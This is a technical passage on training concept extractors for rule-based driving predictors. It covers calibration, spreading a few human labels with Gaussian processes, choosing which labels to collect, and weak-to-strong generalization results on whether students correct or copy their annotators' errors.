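Under the ambulance's emergency rule, the swapped extractor leads to the wrong decision when only a pedestrian or only a red light is present. If the four combinations of pedestrian and red light are equally common, decision accuracy falls from 100 to 50 percent. The most informative rules separate concepts that the original rule treats as interchangeable. Such a test gives no information that concept F1 couldn't provide, but it expresses errors as wrong decisions, which are easier to weigh than a drop in F1.

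To test the extractor on unseen combinations of concepts, the researcher removes all images with a certain combination, such as a cyclist next to a pedestrian, before training and keeps them for the test. Comparing concept F1 on these images with F1 on familiar combinations shows whether the extractor recognises each concept separately. An extractor that entangles concepts can do well on ordinary test images but fail on these. For example, if its output for "bangs" also depends on hair colour, that output may be unpredictable for a colour that rarely appeared with bangs in training.

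Computer-generated datasets such as Shapes3D make this easy because every combination of concepts is available. They also make disentanglement scores more trustworthy, since the metric assumes that the concepts vary independently. In photographs of faces, where lipstick and heavy makeup usually occur together, a low score is harder to interpret.

### From bottlenecks to fixed rules

Most of the comparison's findings about extractors should also hold with fixed rules attached. Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and the LLaVA model all train the extractor before the inference layer, so the type of inference layer can't have affected their concepts. But the task scores depend on the inference layer too. Label-free CBM reached 0.96 on Shapes3D because its weights adapted to its faulty concepts. A fixed rule that requires "red object" and "pill-shaped object" could not adapt. If the extractor found each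 concept 70 percent of the time, independently, the rule would detect only 49 percent of the red pills.

Poor concepts are therefore easier to notice under fixed rules, at least while the extractor stays frozen. Training it jointly with the rules could make the concepts better or worse, and the bottleneck experiments provide no evidence on which is more likely. Leakage also matters less if the rules receive only a yes or no for each concept, because this removes the small differences between scores that can carry extra information.

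Many rule-based predictors use probabilities, though, which then have to be realistic. *Concepts Worth Having* measures this by sorting the test images by predicted probability and tracking how far the running total of predictions drifts from the running total of true labels, as a share of all images. A perfectly calibrated extractor would score close to 0. LaBo scored between 0.77 and 0.89, as expected, because its similarity scores were not meant as probabilities. But even the models trained on human labels scored between 0.32 and 0.41. One likely reason is that their training gave extra weight to rare concepts, which inflates the probabilities.

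Unlike a learned inference layer, a rule can't compensate for inflated probabilities. Suppose a car must stop for any of ten independent reasons, and the extractor gives each a probability of 0.1 on an empty road. All ten concepts are correctly below 0.5, but the rule computes the probability of "stop" as 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65, so the car stops unnecessarily.

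## Correcting the labels with a few human annotations

Correcting an extractor's poor concepts requires better labels for the training images. People can label only a small share of these images, so each human label has to improve the labels of many others. Debole and colleagues' method, VH-CBM (Vision-plus-Human-guided CBM), spreads human labels to similar images.

### Spreading labels with a Gaussian process

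A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts an unknown value from known examples, assuming that similar inputs have similar values. It also gives the uncertainty of each prediction. In VH-CBM, the input is an image's embedding from CLIP or another image encoder, and the value is the image's score for one concept. Each concept has its own Gaussian process. The similarity of two embeddings z and z′ is

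k(z, z′) = α² · exp(−‖z − z′‖² / 2ρ²)

The length scale ρ determines how far a label's influence reaches, and α sets the range of the scores. Training fits both to the human labels.

Suppose a person labels one image as showing a pedestrian, which counts as a score of 1. Before any labels, the expected score is 0 with a standard deviation of 1. If the label is certain and α is 1, a new image has a predicted score of k and a standard deviation of √(1 − k²). The table uses a length scale of 0.5.

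| Distance from the labelled image | Predicted score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.99 |

The label has a strong effect on close neighbours and almost none on distant images, whose uncertainty stays high. With many labelled images, the prediction combines their labels and gives the nearest ones the most weight.

For a concept with several values, such as the colour of an object, VH-CBM computes a score for each value and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A linear inference layer learns to predict the task label from the concept scores. It can train on the whole training set because every image has a task label. A rule-based predictor could replace this layer and apply its rules to the concept probabilities, though Debole and colleagues did not test this.

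VH-CBM uses the VLM's embeddings but not its concept labels. Its predictions fall back on a constant learned for each concept when they are far from any human label. The VLM's concept score might be a better fallback, since human labels would then only have to correct the VLM's mistakes. But the VLM's systematic errors would return wherever there are no human labels nearby.

### Results with 340 labelled images

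Debole and colleagues started with 40 fully labelled images and added labels in five rounds, each equivalent to labelling another 60. The total of 340 was 0.71 percent of the training set for Shapes3D and 7 percent for CUB, with CelebA and the skin-lesion dataset Derma in between. Labelling 340 images for every concept takes 13,260 judgements on CelebA and 38,080 on CUB. For the 21 driving concepts, it would take 7,140 judgements and cost about $95 to $430 at the prices Lu and Zhong collected.

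VH-CBM was tested with embeddings from CLIP and from DINOv3, an image encoder trained on images alone. DINOv3 is unrelated to the detector Grounding DINO. The table shows concept F1.

| Dataset | Ordinary CBM, 340 images | VH-CBM with CLIP, 340 images | VH-CBM with DINOv3, 340 images | Ordinary CBM, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| CelebA | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
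| Derma | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| CUB | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

VH-CBM had better concepts than every fully VLM-guided model, though the margin was small on CUB with CLIP. Its probabilities were also much better calibrated, with an error of about 0.02 to 0.04, compared with 0.32 to 0.41 for the ordinary CBMs trained on all the labels.

Part of VH-CBM's advantage over the ordinary CBMs probably comes from better image features, because the ordinary CBMs used ResNet-18, a small image network. A linear probe, which is a linear classifier trained on the same embeddings and human labels, is a fairer comparison. With DINOv3, the probe did as well as VH-CBM or slightly better on CelebA and Derma. When both methods learned from randomly chosen labels, VH-CBM was ahead in only four of eight comparisons at 340 images.

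The Gaussian process has a clearer advantage in calibration. With CLIP embeddings, the linear probe's calibration error was 0.28 on CelebA and 0.23 on CUB, although the probe was slightly better calibrated than VH-CBM on Shapes3D. A linear probe is therefore a sensible first choice if only yes-or-no concepts matter, but the Gaussian process may be worth the extra work if the rules use probabilities.

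The experiment also needed more labelled images than these 340, because the researchers chose some training settings by concept F1 on separate validation sets of between about 1,000 and 5,000 labelled images. The CUB result may also be optimistic because its human labels probably depend only on the species, and 340 random photographs would include about 160 of the 200 species. If so, a model could get all 112 concepts right for most birds by matching each one to a labelled photograph of the same species.

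### Useful embeddings behind wrong labels

On Derma, LaBo's CLIP similarity scores were barely better than guessing, but VH-CBM reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.88 using CLIP's image embeddings and a few human labels. The embeddings therefore contained much of the information needed to distinguish the lesions, even though comparing them with the lesions' names did not extract it.

If a phrase's embedding points in the wrong direction, the similarity score is wrong even when another direction would separate the images well. Human labels make it possible to find that direction. DINOv3 is an extreme case because it has no text encoder and so can't label a concept from its name, yet its embeddings gave the best concepts on CUB.

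VLMs that answer in words have a similar problem. *Vision language models are blind* (2024) tested VLMs on simple puzzles about circles and line charts, which they often got wrong. A linear classifier trained on the features from one model's image encoder solved at least 99.47 percent of the puzzles. In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) could read the evidence for the correct answer from a VLM's intermediate layers, but it had little effect on the output until the final layers.

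Human labels can't recover information that the image encoder has lost. *Encoded but Unused* (2026) distinguishes two causes of errors such as a VLM calling a red traffic light green. The evidence may be missing from the model's internal representation, in which case the model needs a better image encoder, or it may be present but used incorrectly. A linear probe trained on a few hundred human labels gives a rough indication of which cause applies.

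The distinction matters for street scenes, which none of the four datasets contains. A single embedding represents the whole scene, so a distant pedestrian may barely affect it. Two dark streets could have similar embeddings even though only one has a pedestrian, and the Gaussian process would spread the "no pedestrian" label from one to the other. Computing a separate embedding for each part of the image might help.

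### Learning from classes or from rules

Selvaraj and colleagues keep CLIP's concept scores and learn a correction to them, which a linear layer computes from the image's features. For images with human labels, training brings the corrected scores closer to those labels. For the other images, a contrastive loss makes the scores similar within a class and different between classes.

| Dataset | Concept accuracy before | Concept accuracy after | Labelled examples per class | Share of all concept labels |
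|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 24.4% | 63.5% | 9 | 30% |
| RIVAL | 58.9% | 77.5% | 8 | 0.1% |
| AwA2 | 49.0% | 81.1% | 10 | 1.4% |

The average gain was 29.95 percentage points. CUB had the largest gain and also used the largest share of the labels, about 1,800 photographs for 200 species.

The contrastive loss suits animals but could hurt in the driving task, where a scene with only a pedestrian and a scene with only a red light both belong to the class "stop". The loss would push the two scenes' concept scores together, encouraging the confusion that the human labels are supposed to prevent.

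*Right for the Right Reasons* uses the rules to extend a handful of labels. For each concept, Andolfi and Giunchiglia average the embeddings of the labelled examples to get a prototype, and a new image's concept probabilities depend on its distance from each prototype:

p(c | x) = exp(−‖f(x) − m_c‖²) / Σ_j exp(−‖f(x) − m_j‖²)

Here f(x) is the image's embedding and m_c is the prototype of concept c. The sum covers all concepts in a mutually exclusive group, such as the ten digits. Unlike VH-CBM, this method adjusts the embeddings during training so that the predicted concepts satisfy the rules while staying close to the labelled examples.

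On the task of adding pairs of even or odd digits, one labelled image per digit raised DeepProbLog's concept F1 from 0.04 to 0.96. Pretraining an ordinary extractor on the same images, plus more than 150 altered copies, gave only 0.55. On a puzzle with coloured shapes, the prototypes reached 0.94, but ordinary pretraining did nearly as well, at 0.91. Leaving one of the puzzle's concepts without a labelled example lowered the score to 0.65, and leaving out two lowered it to 0.42.

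The result on real driving images was much weaker. With 126 images labelled for all 21 concepts of BDD-OIA, concept F1 rose from 0.08 to 0.16, but the reported spread of 0.15 is larger than the gain. The 0.08 baseline is far below the 39.4 out of 100 that DeepProbLog reached in the earlier experiment, so the two scores aren't comparable. A few examples can define a handwritten digit but don't cover the many ways a pedestrian can look in a street scene.

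### Choosing which concepts to label

In each round, VH-CBM can use its uncertainty to choose which labels to collect next. On CelebA, labelling 60 random images for all 39 concepts takes 2,340 judgements. VH-CBM instead draws 95 random images, which gives 3,705 image-concept pairs, and people label only the 2,340 most uncertain pairs. Someone might therefore label the hat in a photograph but not the eyeglasses.

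Choosing labels to annotate by uncertainty rather than at random made little difference to the final concept F1. With CLIP embeddings, uncertainty did better than random choice on all four datasets, but only by 0.01 to 0.03. With DINOv3, random choice was better on three datasets and equal on the fourth. The Gaussian process also does not use the rules, so it could select the "pedestrian" label for annotation on a "go" image, where the rule already determines that label.

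The uncertainty of an ordinary neuro-symbolic predictor is no better a guide, because a predictor that has learned a shortcut can be confident about its wrong concepts. In *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024) train several extractors one after another. Each is trained to predict the task labels well while assigning different concepts from the earlier extractors. One extractor might label both pedestrians and red lights as "red light", while another labels both as "pedestrian". Averaging their predictions gives each concept a probability of 0.5, which shows that the rule doesn't distinguish between the two.

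They tested this on the puzzles with coloured shapes, starting from ten labelled red squares. With BEARS, concept accuracy exceeded 90 percent after 50 requests for labels. It levelled off at around 75 percent when the requests were chosen at random or by the ordinary predictor's uncertainty. BEARS takes longer to train because it needs about five to ten extractors.

BEARS finds ambiguous concepts, which aren't necessarily the ones the vision-language model mislabels. When deciding which concepts people should label, it's better to train the extractors on task labels alone, so they don't all learn the same labeling errors from the model.

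When the set of rules is small, a program can list all the solutions and ask about the concept on which they disagree most. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* gives an example with eight solutions in which two well-chosen questions are enough. Each answer in that example fixes the meaning of a network output for every image. A label for one photograph gives much less information, so the number of questions is only a lower limit on the number of labels needed.

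### Filters that need fewer people

Automatic filters can reduce the work by sending only suspicious labels to a person. The simplest filter sends the annotator's least confident labels first. It fails when the annotator gives a wrong label high confidence, as do confidence weights in the training loss.

Another filter compares two annotators and keeps the labels on which they agree. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often both make the same mistake. If their error rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is r, then

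P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + r · √(p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose each annotator misses 20 percent of pedestrians.

| Correlation | Both miss the pedestrian | Share of one annotator's misses that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 56% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.3 is realistic for language models that judge written claims, which Gorbett and colleagues studied. With one kind of classifier trained on the models' internal activations, they measured 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. Both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 percent in different-family pairs, so choosing a different family helped very little. With another kind of classifier, it didn't help at all. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models made more correlated errors.

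A second model is still much more useful than calling the same one twice. *From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, 2026) tested VLMs on finding the right place to click in a screenshot. A cheaper second model exposed 61 percent of GPT-6.1's misses, while a second call to GPT-6.1 exposed 17 percent. The second model also flagged more items for checking.

Confidence can reveal some of the errors that two models share. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, a confidence-based score detected these errors with an area under the ROC curve of 0.77, which fell to between 0.64 and 0.66 on unfamiliar datasets. Asking opposite questions, such as "beard" and "no beard", exposes a model that answers yes to both, but not one that gets both wrong, because its answers are consistent.

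A program can also send a person every image whose concept labels break the rule, but this misses wrong labels that still satisfy the rule. The next table compares the filters when two annotators make the same mistake on a "stop" image.

| Shared mistake | Low confidence | Disagreement | Broken rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both miss a pedestrian, and there is no red light | only if they are unsure | misses it | catches it |
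| Both miss a pedestrian at a red light | only if they are unsure | misses it | misses it |
| Both take tail lights for a red light behind a pedestrian | only if they are unsure | misses it | misses it |

If the annotators are confident, only a person who checks images that have passed all the filters will find the last two mistakes. Part of the human annotation budget should therefore go to these images.

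### Spending 300 labels

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 street scenes, 6,000 with the task label "go" and 4,000 with "stop". Each scene is also labelled with whether a left turn was allowed. The concepts are "pedestrian", "red light" and "left lane clear". The usual driving rule applies, and a second rule allows a left turn if and only if the left lane is clear. The budget is 300 human labels, each a judgement about one concept in one image.

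Labelling all three concepts in 100 random images would waste most of the annotation budget. The second rule already determines all 100 lane labels, and the first determines both other labels in the roughly 60 "go" images. Only about 80 of the 300 labels would add information beyond the rules.

A better plan uses 20 labels to check that the lane rule holds in random images. The other 280 cover both pedestrians and red lights in 140 "stop" images, where the rule doesn't distinguish between them. In the first round, people label 20 random images from each of the four groups defined by the machine labels. The numbers in the table are invented.

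| Machine labels in "stop" images | Images | Wrong in the first 20 | Estimated wrong in the group | Images in the second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 400 | 20 | 400 | 24 |
| pedestrian only | 1,400 | 1 | 70 | 0 |
| red light only | 2,000 | 6 | 600 | 36 |
| both | 200 | 8 | 80 | 0 |

The second round divides the remaining 60 images between the two groups with the most estimated errors, in proportion to those errors. Six errors in 20 images are compatible with an error rate of about 12 to 54 percent, but this rough estimate is enough to decide which groups to check next.

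The "red light only" group has the most errors, although all of its labels fit the rule. If the six errors are mostly pedestrians missed at night, the second round should concentrate on night scenes. A linear probe or a Gaussian process can then extend the new labels to similar images, and the result should be checked against a few more human labels.

People can label more images with the same budget by checking for a pedestrian first in this group. If there is none, a red light is the only explanation for the stop that the rule allows, so they can use the second label on another image.

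## Whether the trained model can outperform its annotator

People can correct only a small share of the concept labels, so the extractor still learns mainly from another model's output. Researchers call the model that supplies the labels (here, the annotator) the teacher and the model that learns from them (the extractor) the student. A student can become more accurate than its teacher, but this depends more on how the label errors are distributed than on how many there are.

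### Random and systematic errors

Suppose an annotator gets 20 percent of its "pedestrian" labels wrong at random. In any group of similar images, about 80 percent of the labels are correct, so an extractor that fits them as closely as possible is always right at a threshold of 0.5.

The trained model needs enough data to outperform its annotator. If the extractor in effect took a majority vote among the labels of similar images, it would be wrong 20 percent of the time with one image, 6 percent with five and 0.4 percent with fifteen.

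Now suppose an annotator is wrong on only 5 percent of the images, but these are all the images of empty crossings, which it labels "pedestrian". With no correctly labelled empty crossings to offset these errors, the extractor that best fits the labels will report a pedestrian at every empty crossing, and more images of the same streets will not change that.

| | Random errors | Errors at every empty crossing |
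|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the labels | 80% | 95% |
| Accuracy of the extractor that fits them best | up to 100% | 95% |
| Its agreement with the annotator on new images | 80% | 100% |
| A perfect extractor's agreement with the annotator | 80% | 95% |

The better labels produce the worse extractor, which also agrees with its annotator more often than a perfect extractor would.

A model's errors are never literally random. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) points out that a teacher's label is a fixed function of the input, so the teacher always mislabels the same inputs. These errors act like random noise only if the student can't detect the pattern in them. For example, if an annotator fails on images with a faint compression artefact that the extractor's network can't detect, those errors are effectively random for the extractor.

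### What favours correction and what favours copying

Besides averaging out noise in the labels, the extractor may improve on the annotator by using better features, for example from an image encoder trained on night driving. The labels then only have to indicate which distinction matters. A simple extractor may also be unable to learn an exception that the annotator applies by mistake, such as "unless the crossing is empty", although the same limitation could stop it from learning something useful.

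Task labels and rules add information that the annotator did not have. Suppose the car could go in three fifths of the images with an empty crossing and had to stop for a red light in the rest. The rule contradicts the annotator's false pedestrian labels only in the "go" images. If training follows the rule wherever it conflicts with the annotator's labels, most empty crossings will count as having no pedestrian. An extractor that ignores the traffic light when judging the crossing will then get the red-light images right too. One that uses the whole image can instead learn to report a pedestrian at an empty crossing whenever the light is red.

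An extractor can copy its annotator most easily when the two share a backbone. CLIP's similarity score is a weighted sum of the entries in the image embedding, once that embedding is scaled to length one, and the weights come from the phrase's embedding. A linear concept layer on the same encoder can therefore reproduce the score exactly, including its errors. The Label-free CBMs that Debole and colleagues trained on Shapes3D and CelebA came close to this arrangement, with CLIP as both annotator and image encoder.

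Even models with different backbones can learn the same associations from similar training data. Long training adds to the risk because the extractor can fit exceptions after it has learned the general pattern.

### Weak-to-strong generalization

The best-known experiments on students that outperform their teachers come from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. As a stand-in, they used small models to supervise large ones. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a large model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the large model on correct labels to find its ceiling. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

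PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

It is 0 if the student does no better than its teacher and 1 if it does as well as with correct labels.

In one of the paper's smaller experiments, the teacher was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that labeled 56.6 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly. The student was a linear classifier on features from DINO, an earlier version of the DINOv3 encoder. It reached 64.2 percent when trained on AlexNet's labels and 74.9 percent when trained on correct ones. Training on AlexNet's labels therefore closed 7.6 points of the 18.3-point gap between AlexNet and the student trained on correct labels, or 42 percent. DINO had never trained on class labels, but its features separated the classes better than AlexNet did.

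The main experiments used language models from the GPT-4 family, whose training compute differed by a factor of up to ten million.

| Task | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | over 20% even with very weak teachers, often over 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | near 0 with the smallest teachers, over 40% for some pairs close in size |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | about 10%, almost never over 20% |

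Burns and colleagues worried that students would learn to imitate their teachers instead of doing the task, and this happened to some extent. In many cases, students agreed with their teacher more often than the teacher was right, so they must have copied some of its errors. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Larger students copied fewer errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to copy them.

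An added confidence loss reduced the copying:

L = (1 − α) · CE(student, teacher's label) + α · CE(student, student's own rounded answer)

CE is cross-entropy, and α rises to as much as 0.75 during training. The second term lets the student keep its own answer when the teacher's differs. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 percent. Using this loss for concepts would need care, because the rounding treats half of each batch as "yes", which is wrong for a rare concept such as a pedestrian, and the second term reinforces whatever the extractor already outputs, including a reasoning shortcut.

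Another experiment, in which the task was to judge answers to science questions, held label accuracy fixed and changed only the kind of error. With random errors, the student became much more accurate than its labels. It barely improved on its labels when the teacher was a linear classifier that used a subset of the student's own features, because the student could reproduce the teacher's errors. When the researchers added random errors to that teacher's labels, the student recovered roughly the teacher's original accuracy, so it filtered out the added noise but kept the teacher's own mistakes. An extractor trained on a VLM's labels could easily do the same.

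### When students correct their labels

Lang and colleagues give conditions under which a student must correct some of its teacher's errors. They assume that the student usually gives similar inputs the same answer. To copy an error, it would then also have to get the correctly labelled neighbours wrong, which makes it fit the labels less well. Within one class, and provided the student fits the labels well enough, they prove that

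true error ≤ d + α · (1 − 3c/2) + u · 2α/(1 − 2α)

Here α is the share of wrong labels, which must be below one half, and d is the share of inputs for which the student's prediction differs from the label. Similarly, u is the share of inputs for which the student's prediction differs from its prediction for at least one neighbouring input. The number c measures how closely the correctly labelled inputs are connected to the wrongly labelled ones, and is near 0 if they are hardly connected.

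Suppose 10 percent of the labels are wrong, the student disagrees with 10 percent of them, and u is 0. If c is 0.9, the student's error is at most 6.5 percent, which is lower than that of its labels. If c is 0, the bound is 20 percent, so improvement is not guaranteed. Pedestrians missed occasionally in daylight resemble the case where c is 0.9, because each has correctly labelled neighbours. If the annotator misses every pedestrian at night, those images have few or no correctly labelled neighbours.

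The researchers tested the theory on film reviews. Their teacher was a crude rule that labelled a review positive if "incredible" occurred more often than "horrible", and negative if it occurred less often. The student was a linear classifier on text embeddings. Its errors below are the worst of five training runs.

| True class | c | Wrong labels | Student's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
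| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The same student corrected most of the errors in one class but none overall in the other. An average over both classes would have hidden this, so an extractor's improvement is worth checking separately for each concept and condition.

The student also classified reviews that the rule left unlabelled. Its error was 16 percent on negative reviews and 29 percent on positive ones, well below the 50 percent expected from guessing. This supports leaving unreliable concept labels blank, as long as the unlabelled images are similar enough to labelled ones.

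*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) examines what happens when a minority of inputs breaks the usual pattern, such as a cow in a desert. If this minority is equally common in the teacher's training data and in the data it labels, a student with enough labels always beats its teacher. If the shares differ, the student may fail to beat its teacher even with unlimited labels. The shares would differ, for example, if an annotator that had seen few night streets had to label a collection full of them. VLM users seldom know how common such scenes were in the model's training data. Liu, Dong and Lei improved the results by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about.

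Burns and colleagues found that keeping only the teacher's most confident labels helped when about 60 percent of the labels were correct, but not when 70 to 80 percent were. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes using the teacher's internal activations, rather than its confidence, to predict which labels to trust.

More machine labels can even make the student worse. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse a linear model in which the student beats its teacher only with an intermediate number of labels. In the example of random errors, more data always helped because the errors were independent from one image to the next. The noise in the linear model is part of what the teacher has learned and affects all its labels in a consistent way, so with more labels the student reproduces the teacher more exactly.

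Training for too long can also reduce the student's performance. In *From Linear to Nonlinear*, Oh, Song and Yun (2025) show that a student with plentiful data corrects labels early in training, and they observe that its performance can decline later. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against excessive training on a weak teacher's labels.

### Models that make the same mistakes

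A student model has less to gain from a teacher model whose mistakes resemble its own. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve pairs of language models on 15 tasks. The students' average accuracy was 75.1 percent before training, and their teachers' was 79.2 percent. The students reached 82.5 percent after training on their teachers' labels, compared with 86.3 percent after training on correct labels.

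The gains were larger when the teacher and student made less similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it was only −0.35 after the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy, so similarity explains much less of the gain than it first appears to. On questions that the teacher got wrong but a student trained on correct labels got right, the student trained on the teacher's labels answered 71.9 percent correctly and repeated the teacher's error on the rest.

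Models often make similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong on one leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. Goel and colleagues compared 130 models and found that mistakes become more similar as models improve.

This also limits how much noise several annotators can average out. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 VLMs from eight families and found that their votes were equivalent to only 2.5 to 3.6 independent votes. On 1.5 to 6.5 percent of the questions, the majority was wrong even though the best model was right. A majority vote turns such shared errors into training labels, however many annotators vote. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) describes 11 cases in which three independently trained VLMs gave the same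 confident wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the image. These cases show that a different image encoder does not always prevent shared errors, but they are weak evidence of how common such errors are.

### How concept annotation differs

In most of these experiments, the student is the more capable model. But with concept labels, the annotator is often a VLM with billions of parameters, and the extractor is a small image network. Liu and colleagues report that several studies have found that distillation, which trains a small model on a large one's output, harms accuracy on minority groups.

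A small extractor may be unable to outperform its annotator even when trained on correct labels. If an annotator's F1 score is 0.90 and the extractor would reach only 0.85 with correct labels, the extractor is unlikely to beat the annotator. It may still be useful because it runs fast and needs little compute. However, size alone doesn't determine which model performs better, since a small network trained on a specialised subject can have better features for it than a large general model.

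Other differences favour concept annotation. The extractor can learn from task labels and rules, which the students in these experiments did not have. People can also check whether a photograph contains a pedestrian, whereas Burns and colleagues were interested in tasks that people can't judge. They found that stopping training at the best moment, as judged by correct labels, would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap on the language tasks. They called this cheating because correct labels would not be available for the tasks they were interested in. It is legitimate for concepts, because people can label a few hundred held-out images and use them to choose when to stop.

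Human labels may also be more useful once a model has trained on machine labels. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on a student's features, and it was 72 percent accurate. Accuracy was 78 percent when the student had first trained on the teacher's labels, and 82 percent when the whole student trained on correct labels. An extractor could similarly train on the annotator's labels first and then get a new final layer trained on human labels. The experiment did not test whether a few hundred human labels would be enough.

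It remains unclear how often trained extractors outperform VLM annotators. Debole and colleagues report precision and recall for the annotators but different measures for the extractors, so their results don't show whether any extractor was more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

### Counting the repeated errors

Comparing accuracy shows whether the extractor is better than its annotator, but not whether it has copied the annotator's errors. To find out, let both label a set of held-out images that people have also labelled, and compute

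share repeated = images both get wrong / images the annotator gets wrong

If the errors were independent, this share would equal the extractor's overall error rate. A much higher share suggests that the extractor has copied the annotator's errors. In the following invented example, the annotator is wrong on 100 of 1,000 images, and two extractors are each wrong on 80.

| | Mostly corrects | Mostly copies |
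|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% |
| Annotator's errors repeated | 10% | 64% |
| Expected if errors were independent | 8% | 8% |
| New errors | 70 | 16 |
| Error consistency | 0.02 | 0.68 |

Both extractors beat the annotator's 90 percent by the same margin. Error consistency, which Goel and colleagues use as the starting point for their own measure, puts the overlap on a common scale:

κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected)

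"Observed" is the share of images on which both models are right or both are wrong, and "expected" is what that share would be if the models' errors were independent. The result is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when both models are wrong on exactly the same images.

The calculation has to treat images with and without the concept separately. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scenes contain a pedestrian, and the annotator and extractor each miss 20 of them and raise 10 false alarms, all independently. Each has an error rate of 3 percent. They will both miss the pedestrian in about eight of the same scenes by chance, so the extractor will seem to repeat 27 percent of the annotator's errors instead of the 3 percent expected from its overall error rate. Among the pedestrian scenes alone, it repeats 40 percent of the annotator's misses, which is the share expected from its own miss rate.

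Errors on difficult images can also look like copying, because a pedestrian in the dark is hard for any model to see. One control is to train the same network on correct labels and count how many of the annotator's errors it makes. If this network makes 20 percent of them and the extractor trained on the annotator's labels makes 60 percent, difficulty explains only part of the overlap. The control is easy to run on computer-generated scenes because they come with correct labels. On photographs, the control network can train on human labels, but it should have as many images as the extractor, because a network trained on fewer will make more errors of its own.

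A second VLM is a poor substitute for the human labels in this test. It may share the annotator's errors, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that models used as judges overstated the accuracy of less accurate models.

The test needs a fair number of annotator errors. If the annotator missed only ten pedestrians and the extractor repeated five of those, the 95 percent confidence interval for the share of misses repeated would run from about 19 to 81 percent.

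The annotator is less useful for finding the extractor's errors if the extractor has mostly copied the annotator's mistakes. In the example with 1,000 images, each extractor makes 80 errors. Comparing its answers with the annotator's would expose 70 errors for the extractor that mostly corrects, but only 16 for the one that mostly copies, because the annotator makes the other 64 as well.
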